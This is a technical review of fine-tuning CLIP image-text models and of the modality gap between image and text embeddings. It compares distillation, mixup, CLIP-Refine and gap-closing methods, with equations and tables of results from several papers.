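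Self-distillation penalises any change from the old model's predictions. Training starts from that model, so the penalty starts at zero and there is almost nothing to learn. Its 52.9% is therefore best read as the score of the untouched model. Comparing the contrastive loss with hybrid distillation is more informative. Hybrid distillation averages the correct labels with the old model's predictions, so if the old model gives 60% to the right caption and 30% to a similar one, the new targets are 80% and 15%. This change alone prevented the entire drop in zero-shot accuracy, and retrieval improved in both directions.

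CLIP-Refine adds a reshaping term to hybrid distillation. At each step it draws a random vector r for every image–caption pair and pulls both embeddings towards it:

$$
L_{\text{random}}=\tfrac12\big(\lVert u-r\rVert^2+\lVert v-r\rVert^2\big)
$$

The term added 1.6 points of zero-shot accuracy and gave the most even spread in the table. Yamaguchi and colleagues say it works by making images and texts follow the same distribution. But the random vectors average to zero, so the average loss is ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) plus a constant, which doesn't pull an image towards its own caption. Any such effect must come from the randomness of the individual steps. When they replaced the random vectors with zeros, accuracy was still 53.8%, so part of the gain doesn't need the randomness.

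The combination also produced zero-shot gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points on five other encoders, including SigLIP. Caption quality mattered more than quantity. Training on 12 million unfiltered web pairs left the ViT-B/32 slightly below its original accuracy, while 4 million filtered pairs raised it to 60.1%.

The test isn't an entirely fair evaluation of mixup. It used only the image–caption blends and a single learning rate. Yamaguchi and colleagues also suspect that their batches of 512 were too small for any contrastive loss to avoid forgetting.

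In *The Geometry of Compromise* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), mixup still did poorly with batches of 4,096 and ten passes over CC3M. ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.2%, and Recall@1 for retrieving COCO captions fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. CLIP-Refine kept both near their original levels, at 63.0% and 53.9%. The main comparison has no model trained with the ordinary contrastive loss, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from mixup's blending and how much from ten passes over noisy web captions.

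Liu and colleagues also designed a method with an adjustable amount of reshaping, and the best amount depended on the task. ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.9% at the weakest setting they report, 0.01, to 52.6% at 0.9, but at 0.9 a text decoder could write much better captions directly from the image embeddings. Results on a clustering test that mixed images with class names were best at 0.7. Whether fine-tuning should reshape the space therefore probably depends on the use.

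### Do the two positions conflict?

The two aims conflict when applied to the same images. If DiVE made all the difference vectors equal, every image-text distance would stay at its pre-trained value. Alignment and uniformity, which mixup tries to change, would then also stay the same under the mixup paper's definitions.

In practice, fine-tuning can reshape some of the embedding space while preserving some of its structure. DiVE constrains the reference images, which leaves the model freer to rearrange the target images. Its similarity score is also unaffected by uniform stretching. If fine-tuning doubled every cosine distance, the embeddings would be more spread out, but the correlation with the old distances would still be 1. Neither team reports the other's measure, so nobody knows how much of the old structure m³-Mix destroys or whether DiVE changes uniformity on the target data.

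The two papers' main results can't be compared directly. The mixup team used a ViT-B/32 and 16,000 labelled images, while Suzuki and colleagues used a ViT-B/16, all of ImageNet and 3 million reference pairs. Preserving the geometry helped most with zero-shot accuracy on other tasks after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which the mixup team didn't measure. Suzuki and colleagues didn't test retrieval, calibration or arithmetic. Reshaping could well do better on arithmetic, because a method that preserves CLIP's geometry would also preserve its poor SIMAT score.

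There is also little reason to think the pre-trained geometry is ideal. CyCLIP, a pre-training method, penalises differences between the similarity of two images and the similarity of their captions. In *AspectCLIP*'s experiments with small models trained from scratch on CC3M, this constraint raised accuracy from 19.9% to 21.5% on ImageNet and from 22.4% to 24.9% on ImageNet-R. *AspectCLIP* itself applies a looser constraint between captions about different aspects of an image. Doubling the weight of this constraint from its best value lowered accuracy, especially under shift, so even a helpful constraint can be too strong.

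A fair comparison would vary the starting point and the fine-tuning method separately. Researchers could start from the original CLIP and from a CLIP-Refine version, then fine-tune each on ImageNet with FLYP, mixup, DiVE, and mixup and DiVE together. Every run would need the same encoder and reference pairs, and runs without a geometric constraint would also need replay. Researchers would then compare the models at equal ImageNet accuracy, over several weight-averaging coefficients, so that no method looks better just because it learned less of the new task.

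If DiVE performed better when starting from the refined geometry than from the original, it would be best to improve the geometry first and then preserve it. If adding mixup to DiVE raised accuracy on the shifted sets without lowering it on other tasks, it would be better to reshape the space for the target images and leave the rest in place. If neither happened, the original geometry would be worth keeping for classification, and reshaping would be useful mainly for tasks where the original space works poorly, such as arithmetic.

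## Does bringing image and text embeddings closer together help?

Geodesic mixup and CLIP-Refine are designed to bring CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, but they retrain the encoders, which also changes much else. A simpler test keeps the encoders fixed and moves all the image embeddings towards the text embeddings, or the reverse. Depending on the direction, this either makes the model's predictions more stable against noise or concentrates them on a few classes and lowers accuracy. Neither result shows that a smaller gap between image and text embeddings raises accuracy under distribution shift, and models trained to have a smaller gap provide only modest evidence that it does.

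### How large is the gap?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the term "modality gap" and defined the gap as the vector between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$
g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i
$$

For CLIP on 5,000 captioned COCO photographs, this vector has a length of 0.82. For comparison, two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. The team found similar gaps in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports lengths of 0.80 to 0.82 for several CLIP models, and 0.49 to 0.57 for SLIP, which adds a contrastive loss between altered copies of the same image.

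The length of g depends only on the two centres, so shuffling all the captions wouldn't change it, even though the images would then have the wrong texts. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also points out that a gap of zero doesn't mean that matching images and texts lie close together.

### Why does training leave a gap?

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the starting weights. An untrained encoder maps all inputs to nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, for example, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images is 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights therefore start with their embeddings in two separate narrow cones.

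The contrastive loss then helps keep the image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings towards each other, the loss at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 rose. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

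Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the differences in starting weights and between images and text by giving two identical encoders two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. Training still produced a gap of 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01, but a gap of only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. The copies had different crops, rotations and noise, so they didn't share all their information, but Fahim and colleagues found a gap even with pairs of identical images.

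Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap between image and text embeddings mostly to captions, which mention far less than the photographs show. The image encoder can't predict which details a caption will include, and this information imbalance limits how similar a matching pair can become. Once the model reaches that limit, it can lower the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar, which pushes images and texts apart.

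To test this, Schrodi and colleagues made pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, and changed only how many of these attributes the captions listed. The gap between image and text embeddings shrank as the captions became more complete. With full captions, training closed even a large initial gap. On 12 million real image–text pairs, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

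They also found a link between the gap and the model's confidence. When they fine-tuned a model on shortened captions, which make the right match less certain, the gap grew more with a frozen temperature than with a learned one. Widening the gap is apparently another way to lower the model's confidence, besides changing the temperature.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, dispute the role of information imbalance. They consider two images with the same caption and argue that the loss is lowest only when all three embeddings coincide. Their own formula doesn't support this. If the images are at distances d₁ and d₂ from the caption, the part of the loss that can change is

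$$
d_1+d_2+2\ln\big(e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}\big)
$$

This equals its minimum, 2 ln 2, whenever d₁ = d₂, however large the distances are. The loss here neither favours nor penalises a gap, so the example doesn't contradict Schrodi and colleagues' explanation.

Information imbalance can therefore widen the gap, but a gap can form without it. Temperature has the most consistent effect. In the *Cross the Gap* fine-tuning experiments, CLIP's gap was 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.007 at a temperature of 1.

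### A gap at right angles to the embeddings

Chowers and colleagues also explain why the gap takes a particular form. They assume that training starts with two tight clusters, one of images and one of texts, that are far apart. Each text embedding then feels a pull towards its own image and a push away from the others. Let Sᵢ be the total probability that all the images in the batch assign to text i. If every image has the coordinate a along the gap and every text has the coordinate b, the net pull on text i in that direction is proportional to

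$$
(1-S_i)\,(a-b)
$$

Early in training, texts slightly nearer the images get more than their share of probability (Sᵢ > 1), so they move away from the images, while texts farther away move closer. The texts therefore end up with about the same coordinate along the gap, and the same happens among the images.

Later in training, nearly all of each image's probability is on its own text, so Sᵢ is about 1 for every text and the net pull along the gap disappears. Training continues to match images with texts in all the other directions. It ends with a loss close to zero and a constant gap that is perpendicular to the differences among the images and among the texts.

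The proof requires Sᵢ to equal 1 for every text from some point in training onwards, which is only approximately true in the team's simulations. The gap closed in those simulations when the temperature was 1 or more. But in real CLIP-style models, the gap vector is nearly perpendicular to the embeddings when they are measured from their own centre.

### Why closing such a gap keeps the same answers

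Suppose a program adds αg to the embedding of every class name, where α sets how much of the gap it closes, and assigns each image to the nearest class. For an image embedding z and a class embedding $t_c$ of length 1,

$$
-\tfrac12\lVert z-(t_c+\alpha g)\rVert^2=z\cdot t_c-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c+\text{terms that are the same for every class}
$$

The first term on the right is the original similarity. If g is at right angles to the differences between the class embeddings, g·t_c is the same for every class. The shift then changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the nearest class does not change.

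However, the shift can make that answer less sensitive to noise. With two classes and the origin halfway between their embeddings, t₁ and t₂, the first class leads by z·(t₁ − t₂), where z is the image embedding. If random noise with standard deviation s is added to each coordinate of t₁ − t₂, the lead changes with standard deviation s‖z‖. Closing the gap reduces ‖z‖, the distance from the image to the midpoint, without changing the lead.

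For example, if the lead is 0.03, the noise has s = 0.03 and the image is at a distance of 1.2, the noise reverses the answer about 20% of the time. Closing a gap of 0.8 at right angles to t₁ − t₂ reduces the distance to 0.89 and the reversal rate to about 13%.

### The projection step

The gap in a real model is not exactly at right angles to the texts, so Chowers and colleagues first remove the part that isn't. If the columns of V are the principal components of the text embeddings, meaning the directions in which they vary, the corrected vector is

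$$
g'=g-VV^{\top}g
$$

The program then moves the texts by g′ instead of g. This needs no training.

The projection can remove most of the gap vector. The embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet class names would normally vary at least a little in all 512 dimensions of a CLIP ViT-B/16, which leaves no direction to move along. The team therefore offers an approximate version that ignores directions with little variance. In an example on ImageNet and COCO, this version lowered accuracy by less than 1% and raised the share of answers that noise did not change by up to about 10%.

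### Tests with noise, rounding and rewording

Chowers and colleagues added random noise to the text embeddings of several models and counted how many answers stayed the same. They tested image classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 100 samples of noise for each setting. Answers became steadily more stable as they moved the image and text embeddings closer together, and less stable as they moved them further apart. Accuracy without noise didn't change.

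The second test was quantisation, which saves storage by rounding each number in an embedding to one of a few levels. Closing the gap first also made the answers much more stable in this test. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the levels covered the range from −3 to 3, while the coordinates of a unit vector lie between −1 and 1. A narrower range would reduce the rounding error even without closing the gap.

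For the third test, the team reworded the answers to the multiple-choice questions, replacing the correct answer with another acceptable one and the wrong answers with random answers from other questions. Accuracy on the altered questions rose as the gap closed. The theory doesn't explain this result. The team found that rewording moves text embeddings almost entirely within the space the texts already occupy, with little change along the gap. If all the candidate answers have the same coordinate along g′, shifting them all together can't change which one is nearest to the image. The new answers must therefore have differed along g′, and the theory gives no reason why this would favour the correct one.

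### Stability is not accuracy under distribution shift

Chowers and colleagues call a model robust if its answers stay the same when noise disturbs the embeddings, whether or not those answers are right. This is different from accuracy under distribution shift. Their theorem implies that moving the embeddings in an exactly perpendicular direction can't improve that accuracy, because the nearest class stays the same for any image. If CLIP mistakes a sketch of a dog for a fox, it will still do so after the move, and noise will be less likely to change the wrong answer.

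The method is therefore useful for someone who stores embeddings at low precision, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar images as such. (Undoing the extra gap that shifted queries create, as TCR does in retrieval, is a different task.)

### What goes wrong with the raw gap vector

Results are less predictable without the projection. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings along the raw vector g and looked for the gap size that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 with a slightly larger gap, and from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT's satellite images with a smaller one.

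Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show how the raw vector can do harm. They subtract αg from every image embedding and add it to every class embedding, so the two centres meet at α = 0.5. The score of class c for an image z becomes

$$
(z-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=z\cdot t_c+\alpha\,z\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2
$$

For a given image, the second and last terms are the same for every class. The third term gives each class its own bonus, αb_c, where

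$$
b_c=-\,g\cdot t_c
$$

Since g is the average image minus the average text, the bonus is largest for a class whose name resembles the average class name but not the average image. Each class gets the same bonus for every image, whatever the image shows.

In tests on ten datasets with a CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by an average of 15.1 points at α = 0.5. Classes with a larger bonus tended to attract more of the extra predictions. The bonus had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class after the shift, 0.80 with the increase in that number, and 0.78 with the number of images wrongly reassigned to the class after being classified correctly before the shift. All three correlations were positive on every dataset.

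At the worst shift for each dataset, 33,804 correct answers became wrong and only 5,238 wrong ones became right. On average, 67% of the new errors went to five classes, which act like hubs in retrieval. A scoring rule designed to counter hubs reduced the average loss at α = 0.5 from 15.1 points to 7.4.

Subtracting the calculated bonus from the scores made the predictions less concentrated across the datasets and in most cases recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is more direct evidence of the cause. A larger encoder, ViT-L/14, had the same problem, losing 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

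### How the two results fit together

Sato et al. and Chowers et al. describe the same term, g·t_c. This term does no harm when it is equal for all classes, and the projection step is one way to make it equal.

An invented example with two coordinates shows the difference. The first coordinate separates dogs from foxes, and the second separates images from texts. Suppose the class embeddings are (1, −2) for "dog" and (−1, −2) for "fox", so their average is (0, −2). The average image is (0.8, 2), because the collection contains more dogs than foxes. The raw gap vector is then (0.8, 4). The two classes differ only in the first coordinate, so the projection removes that coordinate and leaves (0, 4).

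The table shows how moving image and text embeddings halfway towards each other affects a photograph of a dog embedded at (0.3, 2).

| Shift | Image | "Dog" | "Fox" | Score for "dog" | Score for "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.3, 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | −3.7 | −4.3 |
| Half the raw gap vector | (−0.1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Half the projected vector | (0.3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.3 |

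Without a shift, "dog" leads "fox" by 0.6. Shifting by the raw vector closes the gap between the centres completely, but it adds 3.6 to the score for "dog" and 4.4 to the score for "fox", so "fox" wrongly wins by 0.2. The projected vector adds 4 to both scores, which keeps the lead at 0.6 but leaves the centres 0.8 apart.

CLIP normally compares vectors of length 1, and Sato and colleagues rescale all the embeddings to that length after shifting them. This changes the size of the effect. Before rescaling, a shifted class embedding has the squared length

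$$
\lVert t_c+\alpha g\rVert^2=1-2\alpha b_c+\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2
$$

A class with a large bonus has a shorter vector, and dividing by a smaller length makes a positive score even larger and a negative score more negative. This is one reason b_c predicts the favoured classes well but not perfectly. If the bonus is equal for all classes, the shifted vectors all have the same length, and rescaling doesn't affect the ranking.

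Even the best shift can't make image and text embeddings match in their internal arrangement. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours by similarity, once among the images and once among the texts. On sets of 100 classes, the two rankings agreed about as much as random orderings would, which helps explain why shifting the embeddings closer together doesn't improve accuracy.

### Closing the gap by training

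Training can change how the image and text embeddings are each arranged, as well as the distance between them, so it could in principle do better. Schrodi and colleagues found that, among 98 existing models, those with a larger gap tended to be slightly more accurate, apparently because model size, embedding size and training data mattered more than the gap. When they controlled for such factors, a smaller gap went with better performance.

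Sato and colleagues have only weak evidence that trained corrections fail in the same way as the raw shift. Across different versions of CLIP-Refine, accuracy tended to be lower when predictions were more concentrated, but the average rank correlation was −0.49, compared with −0.92 for the raw shift. Training changes the encoders in many ways, so the formula for the bonus doesn't apply. CLIP-Refine also reduced the gap with almost no increase in concentration. They tested only classification and make no claim about retrieval.

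Mager and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO with several losses. Their own loss, xNCE, swaps images and texts in part of each batch, so that a few images are contrasted with other images as well as with captions. A gap between image and text embeddings then raises the loss, because it makes an image more similar to other images than to its own caption. The retrieval test in the table uses one caption per image, so its scores are higher than usual for COCO.

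| Training on COCO | Length of gap vector | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) | Recall@1, text from image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 0.88 | 51.9 | 75.8 |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 54.0 | 75.8 |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 46.3 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive loss with alignment and uniformity terms | 0.12 | 43.6 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 15.5 | 49.7 |

The size of the gap between image and text embeddings is a poor guide to accuracy. Two models with the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than 10 points on ImageNet, and the model with the smallest gap is by far the worst. The 2-point gain from xNCE may be partly due to its higher starting temperature, which was 0.02 rather than the 0.01 used for the ordinary loss. All five models score well below the roughly 67% that this encoder reaches on ImageNet before fine-tuning.

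Of these studies, only *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) reports results on the ImageNet variants. Its model, AlignCLIP, uses the same transformer for images and texts and keeps only the input layers separate. It also adds a loss that pushes image embeddings apart, more strongly if their captions differ in meaning. Eslami and de Melo trained it from scratch on 12 million image–text pairs and compared it with an ordinary CLIP model and with one that shares the transformer but lacks the added loss. The second column gives the average cosine similarity of matching pairs on COCO, and the others give zero-shot accuracy in percent.

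| Model | Cosine of matching pairs | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4 | 27.1 | 39.8 | 6.5 | 19.4 | 23.2 |
| Shared transformer | 0.62 | 32.1 | 27.5 | 40.2 | 6.7 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| AlignCLIP | 0.67 | 32.8 | 29.1 | 41.2 | 7.0 | 20.7 | 24.5 |

AlignCLIP did better on every variant, and Eslami and de Melo conclude that it is more robust to natural shifts. But it gained 1.3 points on the variants and 1.4 on ImageNet itself, so the results may just reflect a slightly better model. The paper gives no error bars for these small differences.

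Sharing the transformer produced three quarters of the increase in similarity between matching pairs but less than half of the gain on the variants. It lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.5% to 56.9%, and adding the loss then raised it to 69.3%. The loss uses a separate, already trained sentence encoder to identify similar captions, so part of AlignCLIP's gain may come from that encoder's training on text rather than from the smaller gap.
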